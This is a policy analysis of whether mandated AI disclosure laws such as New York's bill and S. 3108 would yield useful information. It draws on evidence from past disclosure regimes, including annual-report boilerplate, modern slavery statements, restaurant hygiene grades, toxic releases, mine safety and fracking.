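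The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls and the "fair value" of assets. Each grew sharply when a new requirement took effect. The most generic text about a requirement often came from companies for which it mattered less, although this was less true of fair value. New York's bill could have the same result, because it would cover firms with little AI to describe. A dental chain with sixty staff and one AI booking tool would still have to write about its objectives, oversight and protections.

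The SEC's 2020 rule on human capital has a different weakness. It requires listed companies to describe their workforce where this is material to understanding the business, including the number of employees and any measures or objectives that management focuses on in running the company. But it doesn't define human capital or prescribe the measures. One retailer can report staff turnover while another describes its training programme, and a company that dislikes this year's turnover figure may be able to drop it if managers no longer focus on it.

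The SEC had a reasonable argument for flexibility. Turnover matters a lot in a call centre and less in a firm that owns pipelines, so a fixed list would make some companies report figures nobody needs. An analyst who follows ten retailers can call them and ask for what is missing, but a state labor department that must add up thousands of filings can't. If the insurer could choose its own measure of AI use, it might report 1,500 chatbot licences, which make it look modern, and leave out the 60% of claims that a model settles.

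### Modern slavery statements

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on what they are doing to prevent forced labour in their operations and supply chains. The act suggests six topics for the statement but requires none of them. *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK 2022* (Young and Gad, 2022), a report for the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting regulator, scored the statements of 100 listed companies.

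| Topic | Companies giving full disclosure |
|---|---|
| Policies | 46% |
| Structure of the business and supply chain | 42% |
| Due diligence | 39% |
| Risk assessment | 36% |
| Training | 26% |
| Effectiveness | 17% |

Companies were much better at describing their policies than at reporting whether the policies worked. Only a quarter disclosed results against performance indicators. Longer statements weren't necessarily more informative, and some very long ones were mostly boilerplate. Companies did better on the act's narrower instructions, such as the requirement to link to the statement from their homepage, which 87% did. New York's item on protections would probably produce the same pattern, with many firms listing an AI policy and few reporting the results of testing it.

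Weak enforcement makes vague statements safer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, 40% of companies persistently failed to comply with the act, and the government issued no injunctions or penalties for failing to report.

Australia tried to fix the vagueness with a 2018 act that requires companies with revenue above A$100 million to report on set criteria, such as the risks in their supply chains and how they assess whether their actions work. Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *AIMS.au*, had people label the sentences in 5,731 of the resulting statements. Even for the best-covered criterion, what companies did to reduce the risks, only 20% of sentences were relevant on average, though some of the rest dealt with other criteria. Two trained readers often disagreed about which sentences described such actions, and both marked only about 53% of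 the sentences that at least one of them marked. Officials can't compare companies on an action if careful readers can't agree on whether a company has described taking it.

Compulsory topics therefore seem to help less than hoped, although these studies don't compare the two countries directly. Chris Evans, Australia's anti-slavery commissioner, welcomed progress among the hundred largest listed companies but criticised others for "only superficial statements" (Medianet, 2025).

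British companies have written better statements when someone with influence read them. CCLA, a British fund manager, ranks large listed companies by name on their public disclosures about modern slavery. The ranking supports a coalition of investors who manage £19.3 trillion. In CCLA's *Modern Slavery UK Benchmark 2025* (2025), 60 of 111 companies improved their score in a year, and 56 were in the top two tiers, compared with 37 in the first ranking in 2023. Thirty-five companies disclosed a case of modern slavery or signs of it, which companies rarely do in boilerplate, and 11 of them hadn't done so in the two previous rankings.

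CCLA has a reason to present its own ranking as a success, and because it scores what companies publish, some may have learned what earns points. Sixty-eight companies engaged with CCLA during the process, most by reviewing their draft assessment. Still, a company has a reason to rewrite last year's text when an investor who may vote against its accounts gives it a low score by name. New York's bill wouldn't create a reader who could single out companies this way if the department published only totals.

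### Conflict minerals

US law also requires companies to report on minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. Companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must ask where the metal came from. If it may have come from the region, they must investigate further and file a report. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023. An estimated 94% of companies had investigated further, and 62% of those, or about 58% of all filers, still couldn't determine whether their minerals came from the region.

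The corresponding failure rate for 2015 filings was 67%, according to GAO (2016). The estimates can be off by as much as ten percentage points, so the rate may not have changed in eight years. Companies got better at answering the harder question of whether their minerals had financed armed groups. About 3% of those that investigated could answer it in 2015. In 2023, 15% could, and all of them said no.

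These filings are a disappointing guide to where metals come from, but they are more informative than a boilerplate sentence about responsible sourcing. Each company had to reach a finding that fit one of a few categories, so GAO could count the companies that didn't know and track that number over a decade. An AI disclosure form could allow the same kind of count by including "we don't know" among the permitted answers.

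The reasons for not knowing would probably be similar. Companies trace their minerals by sending questionnaires to suppliers, and an estimated 43% of those filing in 2023 complained of incomplete or inaccurate replies. Some suppliers reported on everything they sell, not just what that customer had bought. The insurer would have to send similar questions to the vendors of its forty products, and a vendor might list every AI feature it offers without checking which ones the insurer had switched on.

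### When routine text carries information

Studies of share prices suggest that readers can learn something from standard company prose, though critics of mandated disclosure sometimes conclude otherwise. Nelson and Pritchard cite work by the accounting researcher John Campbell and colleagues (2014), who found that companies with longer risk sections in their annual reports went on to have shares that were more volatile and moved more with the wider market. So the length of the section carried some information about how risky the company was, even if many of the sentences were generic.

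According to BloombergQuint, *Lazy Prices*, a study by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, found that investors barely reacted when a company changed the text of its annual report, but that the changes strongly predicted later movements in its share price. The changes are informative because companies normally copy last year's text, so a new paragraph probably means that something has happened.

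New York could use this method, but it would need software to find the differences and at least two years of filings in a comparable format. Investors could also use share prices to test whether a change in wording meant anything. A labor department has no equivalent, although it could check whether firms that rewrote their AI answers later cut their payrolls.

### AI in annual reports

Annual reports already contain a great deal of text about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports on a search of more than 30,000 American 10-K filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, so they warned investors about AI without saying what they used it for.

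The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. Boilerplate was common, though they didn't measure how common. They found no statements about AI displacing workers. Companies have to report risks to the company or its securities, and displacement is mainly a risk to workers.

The best evidence on how specific disclosures are comes from Britain. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. But only 4.3% of all reports discussed the risk substantively, typically by explaining how the harm would arise and giving concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Since 2023, only about one in ten of the reports that mention AI risk has been substantive,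 while the number mentioning it has risen sharply.

Jaworski and Sutton put only about 11% of the reports that mention AI risk in their boilerplate category, which is narrow, and rate most of the rest as moderate. One of their examples of a moderate statement is "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", which would be true of nearly any large firm. By this report's definition, much of the moderate text is also boilerplate. The scores are approximate, because one person checked the model's ratings on 474 passages and the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgement.

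Companies were more specific about their use of AI than about its risks. Of the reports that described AI adoption, 33.8% were substantive, compared with 10.4% of those that mentioned AI risk. If the same holds for New York's form, the item on objectives would get more specific answers than the items on oversight and protections, where details could reveal a weakness.

The SEC has so far been reluctant to ask companies for more. Its Investor Advisory Committee voted on 4 December 2025 to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" and wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report material deployments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A draft quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) would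 have put these disclosures in existing parts of the annual report.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea the same day, saying that companies must already report material AI matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules", he said, as quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins. But those rules have included a warning against boilerplate since 2005, and companies wrote the AI text in their 10-K filings under them. Under the committee's proposal, a company could still satisfy the request about board oversight by writing that its audit committee oversees AI, which would tell investors very little. Only the request to report deployments would be hard to answer without giving specifics.

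Atkins accepts that generic warnings are a problem. He has suggested moving risks common to every industry out of company filings and into a shared list, according to Mondaq. If that list included a general warning about AI regulation, investors could see more easily which companies had disclosed risks specific to them.

### Exaggerated claims

The SEC has punished companies for false claims about AI, known as AI-washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over misleading statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but staff had to step in for the vast majority of them.

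Each company got into trouble for a specific claim that investigators could check. Presto would have been safer writing that it "uses AI to enhance the customer experience". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that shareholders have also sued companies for saying too little about the risks of their AI. A vague warning is the obvious compromise because it protects the company against both kinds of complaint.

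AI-washing cases do little to correct a form on which firms have reason to understate AI's effects. But they give firms a reason to be accurate with investors, which makes statements to investors a better check on the form.

### Questions that resist boilerplate

New York's labor department could replace the open-ended items with questions that a lawyer couldn't answer without first asking the claims department.

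| Item in the bill | Question that invites boilerplate | Question that resists it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What do you use AI for? | In which of these processes did AI make decisions last year, and in what share of cases? |
| Human oversight | How do people oversee your AI? | How many AI decisions did staff review, and how many did they reverse? |
| Protections | What safeguards do you have? | When did you last test the system, what faults did you find, and when did you fix them? |

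A firm could still lie or choose a flattering definition of "review", as the self-driving companies could with disengagements. But it couldn't copy another firm's answer without risking a false statement, and it would have to check the numbers every year. Blanks and "we don't know" would be informative too. If 60% of insurers didn't know how often staff overruled their models, a regulator would learn something important about how insurers oversee them.

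Fixed questions miss whatever their designers didn't think of, so the form should keep one open-ended question. The department could show each firm its answers from last year and ask what has changed and why. Copying would then do no harm, because the department would already have the old text and readers could go straight to the new part.

The department would also need a rule for rejecting vague replies. *Judging by the Rules* (2025), which deals with modern slavery statements, gives examples. A company has described a risk if it names a region, an industry or a commodity, but not if it only says slavery "might exist" in its sector. A company that says its risk is low must explain why. Under a similar rule for AI, the department would reject any answer on oversight that named no system, number or date.

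Officials could apply the rule without reading 50,000 filings themselves. Jaworski and Sutton's model labelled more than 24,000 passages, and a similar one could flag answers that break the rule. But firms could also use a model to write paragraphs with just enough detail to pass, so staff would still need to question a sample of the firms that passed. The department would also have to return rejected answers as incomplete.

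Small firms would need a quick way to complete the form. A dental chain whose only AI is a booking tool should be able to tick one box and stop. If the department required a paragraph on oversight, the chain would probably copy one from elsewhere.

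## When mandated disclosure has changed behaviour

Even specific and accurate reports change behaviour only if somebody acts on them, and the fourth premise of the case for disclosure is that somebody will. Governments have tested this premise for decades by requiring disclosure from factories, restaurants, mines and hospitals. Disclosure has sometimes changed what organisations do, though the most famous success looks weaker than it used to.

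### Two views of disclosure

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen American and international disclosure policies and found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how disclosure changes behaviour through an "action cycle". A law makes organisations publish new information. Users notice it, work out what it means for them and act differently, and the organisations notice the change and respond. Suppose a county makes a restaurant display a C hygiene grade in its window. Some diners see the grade and eat elsewhere, and the owner notices the drop in takings and cleans the kitchen. The cycle fails if diners ignore the grade, if they have nowhere else to eat, or if the owner attributes the drop to something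 else.

Mandated disclosure can also change behaviour without achieving what lawmakers wanted. Congress required nutrition labels in order to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight. A shopper who used the label to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat changed what they bought without reducing their risk of heart disease.

Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems. They judged three highly effective (company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage-lending data), three moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic releases and workplace chemical hazards) and two ineffective (hospital safety reports and advance notice of plant closings). The plant-closing notice, known as the WARN notice, is the only one of the eight designed for people about to lose their jobs.

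The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) traces the failure to the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the firms that must comply and, above all, readers' limited ability to use the information. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to identify which problems need a real regulatory response instead.

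Critics and defenders of mandated disclosure agree that many rules fail, but disagree about whether better design can fix them. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring cases where disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's typical example is the fine print that consumers click through without reading. Labor department analysts and union researchers are paid to read reports, so the complaint about overwhelmed readers applies less to AI filings than to mortgage forms, but the complaint about firms' incentives applies equally to both.

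### The restaurant grades

For years, the strongest evidence against pessimism about mandated disclosure was Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing cards for restaurant windows, with grades from A to C based on its hygiene inspections.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied the effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection results, revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions across California. They reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They also found that restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue hadn't responded to hygiene at all before the cards.

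The drop in illness among diners was the most important finding because it suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner. Higher grades alone might have meant that inspectors marked more generously once a grade could cost an owner money.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) came to doubt that finding while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, when they discovered that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* therefore re-examined Los Angeles using hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used data for 1995 to 1999.

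The longer series showed a very large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch. It peaked in about 1994 and was already fading when Los Angeles introduced grades. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "effect". The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they compared it with its neighbours instead of the whole state and corrected a flaw in the statistical model.

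In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original result but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the county's grades might have improved hygiene in the counties around it. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. An egg-borne outbreak seems a much better explanation, so the 20% figure shouldn't count as evidence that disclosure works.

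The other two findings still stand, since Ho and colleagues didn't retest them, but without the fall in illness, generous marking is again a possible explanation for the rise in scores. The Transparency Policy Project itself notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's earlier finding of grade inflation in San Diego.

This is a problem for the wider theory. Ho and colleagues point out that *Full Disclosure* treats restaurant grades as the archetype of good disclosure, and that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited them as a success. Nearly thirty jurisdictions adopted grading after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

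Customers seem to respond to restaurant hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing the scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning about the low score cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

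### Toxic releases

In 1984 a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India. Two years later, after smaller accidents in the United States, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires manufacturers to publish how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory releases. According to figures collected by Fung and colleagues, reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, then by about 10% over the next five years.

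The people the law was meant to inform had little influence on companies. Home buyers and job seekers mostly ignored the data, and house prices showed no apparent effect. Investors did react at first. Companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures. A later study found that the 40 companies whose shares had reacted most went on to cut releases by 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, against 0.17 pounds at other firms weighted to match their industries. Some of that difference could be chance, since a firm with an unusually bad first report is likely to have a better one later, but the 40 also improved more than the 40 largest polluters.

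Researchers still dispute how much of the national fall in reported releases was real. Some companies changed how they estimated or defined a release, and others dropped out of the data by falling below a reporting threshold. Some replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted one that may have been worse. Companies also had to comply with clean air and clean water laws. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior*, a study of oil refineries, explains that analysts can't remove the effect of those laws by leaving out the chemicals they cover, because a refinery that changes its process to meet an air rule may also release less of chemicals the rule doesn't cover.

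There is also no national data on releases from before the inventory required companies to report them, so nobody can check whether releases were already falling at the same rate.

Measuring pollution in pounds also distorted the response. Journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, so a manager could improve a factory's position more by cutting 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent than by eliminating 50 pounds of a carcinogen. The inventory probably did push some companies to pollute less, especially those the press named. Nobody can say how much of the total fall it caused, but Fung and colleagues' description of it as "moderately effective" seems about right.

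### Mines and wells

Two later studies have much better designs, and both found that disclosure changed conduct.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires SEC-registered companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law changed only where investors would come across them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that after the rule, injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11% at these companies' mines relative to mines not owned by SEC-registered companies. Karen Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, which describes a version of the study covering 151 owners, gives 13% for injuries.

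Investors appear to be part of the reason. An earlier version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39%, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion, when it disclosed an imminent danger order, an inspector's finding of an immediate threat to miners. The improvement came with lower productivity at the mines. SEC-registered owners also differ from private ones in size and many other ways, so the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the rule.

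Fracking rules went further, because they made new information public. Fracking releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure, and brings up large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From about 2010, American states began requiring operators to disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) tested whether this affected rivers and streams in 16 states, using data on 154,324 wells and 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019.

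The evidence on fracking disclosure rules comes from water monitoring stations rather than operators' reports. The stations already measured bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are highly concentrated in fracking wastewater. The researchers compared areas that had fracking with nearby areas that didn't, before and after each state's rule took effect. Concentrations fell by 9% to 14%, though the fall in bromide generally wasn't statistically significant. Pollution also tends to spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces the most wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22%.

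Several checks support the conclusion that disclosure caused the fall in salt levels. Other kinds of water pollution didn't fall in the same way, nor did salt levels in areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. Allowing for other new drilling and wastewater regulations made no real difference to the result. States chose when to adopt their rules, and local anger about pollution might have influenced the timing, but the researchers tested for this and judged the timing close enough to random.

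After the disclosure rules took effect, local newspapers covered fracking's environmental effects more, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where listed companies owned more of the wells. Operators drilled slightly fewer new wells, and output per well didn't change. Most of the improvement came from operators handling wastewater more carefully, with fewer spills and leaks.

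The fracking evidence is the most encouraging for supporters of AI disclosure, because practices improved even though fracking was legal and brought large economic benefits, and no official was grading anyone's performance. But the improvement depended on local people who cared about a specific harm and had a newspaper to help them complain about it.

### Better numbers, by another route

Firms can improve a published figure in ways its designers didn't intend. From the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery so that patients could avoid bad hospitals. A surgeon might operate on 160 routine patients a year, of whom 2% die, and 40 very sick ones, of whom 10% die, for an overall death rate of 3.6%. If the surgeon stopped taking the very sick patients, the rate would fall to 2% without any operation going better.

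Statisticians adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but some physicians thought the adjustment inaccurate. One analysis of the two states, summarised by Fung and colleagues, linked the report cards with more surgery on healthier patients and with more severely ill patients going to better hospitals. According to Ho and colleagues, the analysis concluded that patients were nonetheless worse off overall because of how providers selected them. Surgeons seem to have changed their conduct because they expected patients to read the report cards, although few patients knew the cards existed and most went on relying on friends, family and their own doctors.

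Pay-gap reporting has narrowed pay gaps. A Danish law of 2006 required firms with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics broken down by sex. The economist Morten Bennedsen and colleagues compared firms just above that size with firms just below it and found that the gap narrowed, mainly because men's pay rose more slowly. Britain has required employers with at least 250 staff to publish their pay gaps since 2017. Jack Blundell compared employers on either side of that threshold and found that the gap narrowed by about 1.6 percentage points, again mostly because men's pay grew more slowly.

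Suppose a firm pays men £20 an hour and women £18, a gap of 10%. If it freezes men's pay and raises women's by 2%, in line with the rest of the industry, the gap falls to about 8%, but women earn no more than they would have done anyway. Whether that counts as success depends on whether lawmakers wanted equal pay or better pay for women. Either way, the firm has changed its behaviour, which many disclosure rules never achieve.

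A growing firm could respond to the AI job bills in a similar way. Because neither bill counts jobs a firm never creates, an insurer worried about headlines on AI layoffs could keep its existing staff and use a model to handle all the additional work as it grows. The staff would benefit at the expense of people looking for their first job in claims.

### What the successes had in common

Where disclosure has worked, it has usually given readers a simple number to compare and identified who was responsible. Usually, some users could also go elsewhere or apply pressure, and someone other than the discloser checked the facts. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and some of them don't fit it fully. The fracking disclosures listed chemicals rather than giving a simple number, and polluted water was hard to trace to one operator when several worked in the same area. But residents knew who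 was drilling and where, and the water monitors didn't belong to the operators.

Mortgage lending best shows why people who use disclosed data need a way to put pressure on companies. American banks have had to publish data on their loans since 1975, and changes in 1989 added applicants' race, sex and income. Community groups used the data to show which banks were turning down minority applicants. Banks had an obvious reason to care, because regulators could consider a bank's lending record when it asked to merge with another, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. The minority share of home-purchase loans rose from 17% in 1993 to 25% in 2000. That rise doesn't prove the rule worked, because the economy was strong and one study found that most of the growth came from lenders outside the law that gave regulators this power.

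AI deployment reports, as the two American bills would design them, do poorly on these conditions.

| Condition | S. 3108 | New York's bill |
|---|---|---|
| A simple number readers can compare | Partly met: simple counts, but firms would interpret "substantially due" differently | Partly met for the counts, not met for the descriptions |
| A named firm | Possibly met for listed companies | Not met if the state publishes only totals |
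| A user who can go elsewhere or apply pressure | Mostly not met | Mostly not met |
| Someone who checks | Met for headcounts, not for causes | Met for headcounts in New York, not for causes |

Officials could help meet the first condition by asking for AI's share of decisions in named processes, and the fourth by auditing a random sample of firms. The second depends on a political choice about whether to publish firms' names. The third is harder to meet by redrafting a form, because it depends on who has power over the firm.

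Investors can influence how companies respond to disclosure, but they may push in the wrong direction. An imminent danger order at a mine is bad news for both shareholders and miners, but shareholders might welcome a report that a bank has cut 3,000 jobs because of AI. If the bank's share price rose, other banks would have a reason to report large figures, and some would inflate theirs. Customers could leave, but few people choose a bank by its staffing. The labor department could spend more on retraining, which might help the workers but would not give the bank a reason to act differently.

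Unions are the closest equivalent to the local groups that made fracking disclosure work, since they can bargain over what they learn. But more than 90% of private-sector workplaces in the United States had no union when Fung and colleagues wrote, and neither bill guarantees that a union could see a firm's own filing. A state could also copy the mortgage rules by considering a firm's AI record when the firm applied for a subsidy or public contract. This would make the firm care more about what its filing contained, but it would also increase the incentive to make the filing flattering.

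### AI use is not itself a harm

Nearly everyone wants less toxic waste and fewer mining injuries, so lower figures for these are good news. Lower reported AI use could be good or bad. A hospital that reports no AI may be protecting its patients from an unreliable system, or it may be missing tumours that a good one would find. If the public treated AI use as a kind of pollution, firms would have a reason to avoid useful systems, or to keep them and call them something else.

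Fracking is a closer comparison than pollution in general, because the drilling had benefits. Lawmakers could require operators to disclose their drilling without deciding whether there should be more or less of it, and the researchers could then measure the harm separately, in the water. An AI disclosure rule would also need a separate measure of harm, as salt in the water was for fracking. For jobs, that might be how many displaced workers are still out of work a year later. For the insurer's claims model, it might be how many valid claims the company refuses.

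The insurer's own filing wouldn't settle the second question. In the earlier example, its adjusters overturned 3% of the model's proposed refusals. If a rival's adjusters overturned only 0.5%, the rival may have a better model, or its adjusters may approve whatever the model suggests. A regulator could find out which by having independent adjusters reassess a random sample of refused claims without seeing the original decisions. If they disagreed with 2% of the insurer's refusals and 9% of the rival's, customers would have something close to a hygiene grade.

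The regulator would have to sample all refused claims, not just those the model handled. Otherwise an insurer could send difficult claims to people and keep the easy ones for its model, much as a surgeon can turn away the sickest patients. A grade that covers every refusal would work whether or not insurers disclosed their use of AI, and customers don't need to know whether a person or a model decided their claim. The AI report would matter mainly to the regulator, who would want to know why one insurer's error rate was four times another's and whether other companies used the same model.

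This suggests that AI disclosure is most likely to change behaviour when it accompanies a measure of harm collected by someone other than the disclosing company. Without such a measure, readers would have to guess whether more AI was good or bad, and they would probably disagree.

### The effect of having to measure

Some supporters expect disclosure to change firms even if nobody reads the reports, because a company that has to count something may be surprised by the total. A safety manager may also find it easier to get money for a repair once the problem appears on a form the chief executive signs. Fung and colleagues mention this second possibility, that required disclosure strengthens people inside the company who had been asking for change without success.

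The toxics inventory seems to fit, because major manufacturers promised drastic cuts in emissions nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. Their managers may have been shocked by what they had measured, but they may equally have expected bad publicity. Either reaction would explain the early promises.

Rules on chemical hazards at work offer a cleaner example. From 1983, American chemical suppliers had to send hazard information sheets with their products, and employers had to pass the information on to their workers. The sheets were hard to read: workers in one test understood only about two-thirds of the content. There is also little evidence that workers used them to choose safer jobs. Yet about 30% of employers in a GAO survey had switched to less hazardous chemicals. Workers mostly couldn't use the information, so its most important users may have been the employers who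 had to handle it. Some employers probably feared lawsuits, though, and the survey can't show how many would have switched without the rules.

The mine-safety study shows that disclosure can change behaviour by bringing existing information to a new audience. Companies already had their safety records, and the government already published them, so the rule can't have taught owners much about their own mines. Injuries apparently fell because the records reached investors and managers knew they would.

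For AI, the measuring effect is most plausible where firms don't already know the answer. A bank almost certainly knows how many people it laid off. It may not know which of its purchased products contain AI, who is responsible for each one, or how often staff overrule them. The tax service's incomplete list suggests that even an organisation with a written policy can lose track. That is a reason to ask for lists, dates and test results, which firms would have to gather.

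Some employers audited their hiring software for bias under New York City's hiring law but kept the audits private. If measuring bias is enough to change behaviour, some of these employers should have repaired the software or stopped using it. The audits are private, so job applicants have no way to tell whether any did.

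## What regulators and statistical agencies could learn

A regulator can often order an employer to hand over a private bias audit that job applicants can't read. Regulators and statistical agencies also employ people to read filings, so they are the users most likely to benefit from AI reports. They would mainly use the reports to decide where to send inspectors, which industries need rules, and how much retraining and unemployment support to fund. The reports are only worth collecting if they improve on what officials already know, which for some of these decisions is a good deal.

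### Where to inspect

Inspectors need the names of firms, which statistical surveys can't supply. The Census Bureau promises not to pass firms' answers to enforcement agencies, so a survey might find that 30% of insurers let a model refuse claims without revealing which ones. Agencies without a list of names mostly wait for complaints. Waiting works fairly well for unpaid wages, because workers know the money didn't arrive, but badly for software that ranks job candidates, as New York City's two complaints in two years suggest.

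If 80 insurers had to report how many claim refusals their models proposed and how many of those refusals staff reversed, and 12 insurers reported reversing fewer than one in a hundred, a state with four examiners would know which insurers to examine first. The low rate wouldn't prove that the 12 were refusing valid claims, since their models might be very good. State insurance regulators may not need a new law for this, because they license insurers and can already demand such figures. Agencies that enforce discrimination law don't license the companies they oversee, so they would probably gain more from a new law.

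Neither bill asks for these figures, and New York's labor department might not share what it received with other agencies.

### Which industries need rules

The Census Bureau's business survey already measures AI use by industry, but usage is a poor guide to where rules are needed. A software company may use AI all day to write code, while a tenant-screening firm uses a single model to reject thousands of people. Lawmakers would want to know what AI decides, whom those decisions affect, and how often they are wrong.

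Firm reports could answer the first two questions if the form asked about named processes. But a regulator could also send a compulsory questionnaire to 200 tenant-screening firms, and a single round might be enough to decide whether the industry needs rules. The advantage of an annual report from every employer is that it might turn up an industry nobody was worried about, while officials who choose whom to question can investigate only what they already suspect.

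### How much support to pay for

A state owes the same unemployment benefits whether or not AI caused a job loss, but the cause matters for retraining, because a clerk laid off in a downturn may find a similar job later, while one whose work a model has taken over probably won't. In a hypothetical state, employers lay off 12,000 office clerks in a year and a training place costs $8,000. The state would need 1,200 places ($9.6 million) if AI caused 10% of the layoffs and 3,600 places ($28.8 million) if it caused 30%. Firms' reports wouldn't narrow that range much, because the insurer with the claims model could defend any answer from 100 fewer jobs to 10 more.

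The state can also estimate the need from its quarterly wage records, which show who is back on a payroll. If 4,000 of the 12,000 clerks still have no wages after six months, the state needs roughly 4,000 places, whether or not AI was the cause. This method is slow, and it counts people who moved to another state or started a business as jobless. It also misses young people whom no insurer ever hired, but both bills would miss them too.

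### What AI suppliers can see

Provider-side data are usage records held by the companies that supply AI systems. In some ways they are better than anything a firm could report, because the supplier's computers log every request. Nobody has to remember how often staff used a chatbot or decide whether it counts as AI.

A Senate bill would bring some of these records to the Labor Department. Senator Warner, who also co-sponsored S. 3108, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, on 30 April 2026. AI suppliers and their large customers could choose to submit aggregated figures on the kinds of task people use AI for, such as coding, writing or translation. They could break these down by place, by users' age range and over time. The department would publish the combined data in an online database and report to Congress every year.

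The data would have to be at least 91 days old when submitted, though a first submission could go back two years. In FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*, Budd said policymakers needed "real-time data", which the bill's delay would rule out. The delay may be meant to protect commercial secrets, since three-month-old usage figures are less helpful to a competitor. The delay wouldn't matter much to someone planning next year's training courses.

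Senator Warner's office's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters, along with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The companies' support is easy to understand because the bill would require little of them. Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies couldn't hold a refusal against them. The published data couldn't identify any supplier or employer. If a participating company knowingly misrepresented its data, the department could seek a court order but not a fine. The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*, a briefing from a business research group, points out that rival bills probably worry companies more because they focus on job losses and sometimes compel disclosure.

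Voluntary collection can work. The Conference Board notes that the Labor Department's O*NET database, which describes the skills and knowledge needed in about 1,000 occupations, relies on it. But workers have little reason to hide what their jobs involve, whereas an AI supplier might prefer not to show how much of its business comes from automating call centres. Companies can also stop disclosing. Under pressure from shareholders and Democratic officials, many large American companies had begun publishing the workforce diversity form they file with the government. But 24 companies in the S&P 100 that released the form in 2024 did not release it in 2025, according to Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*.

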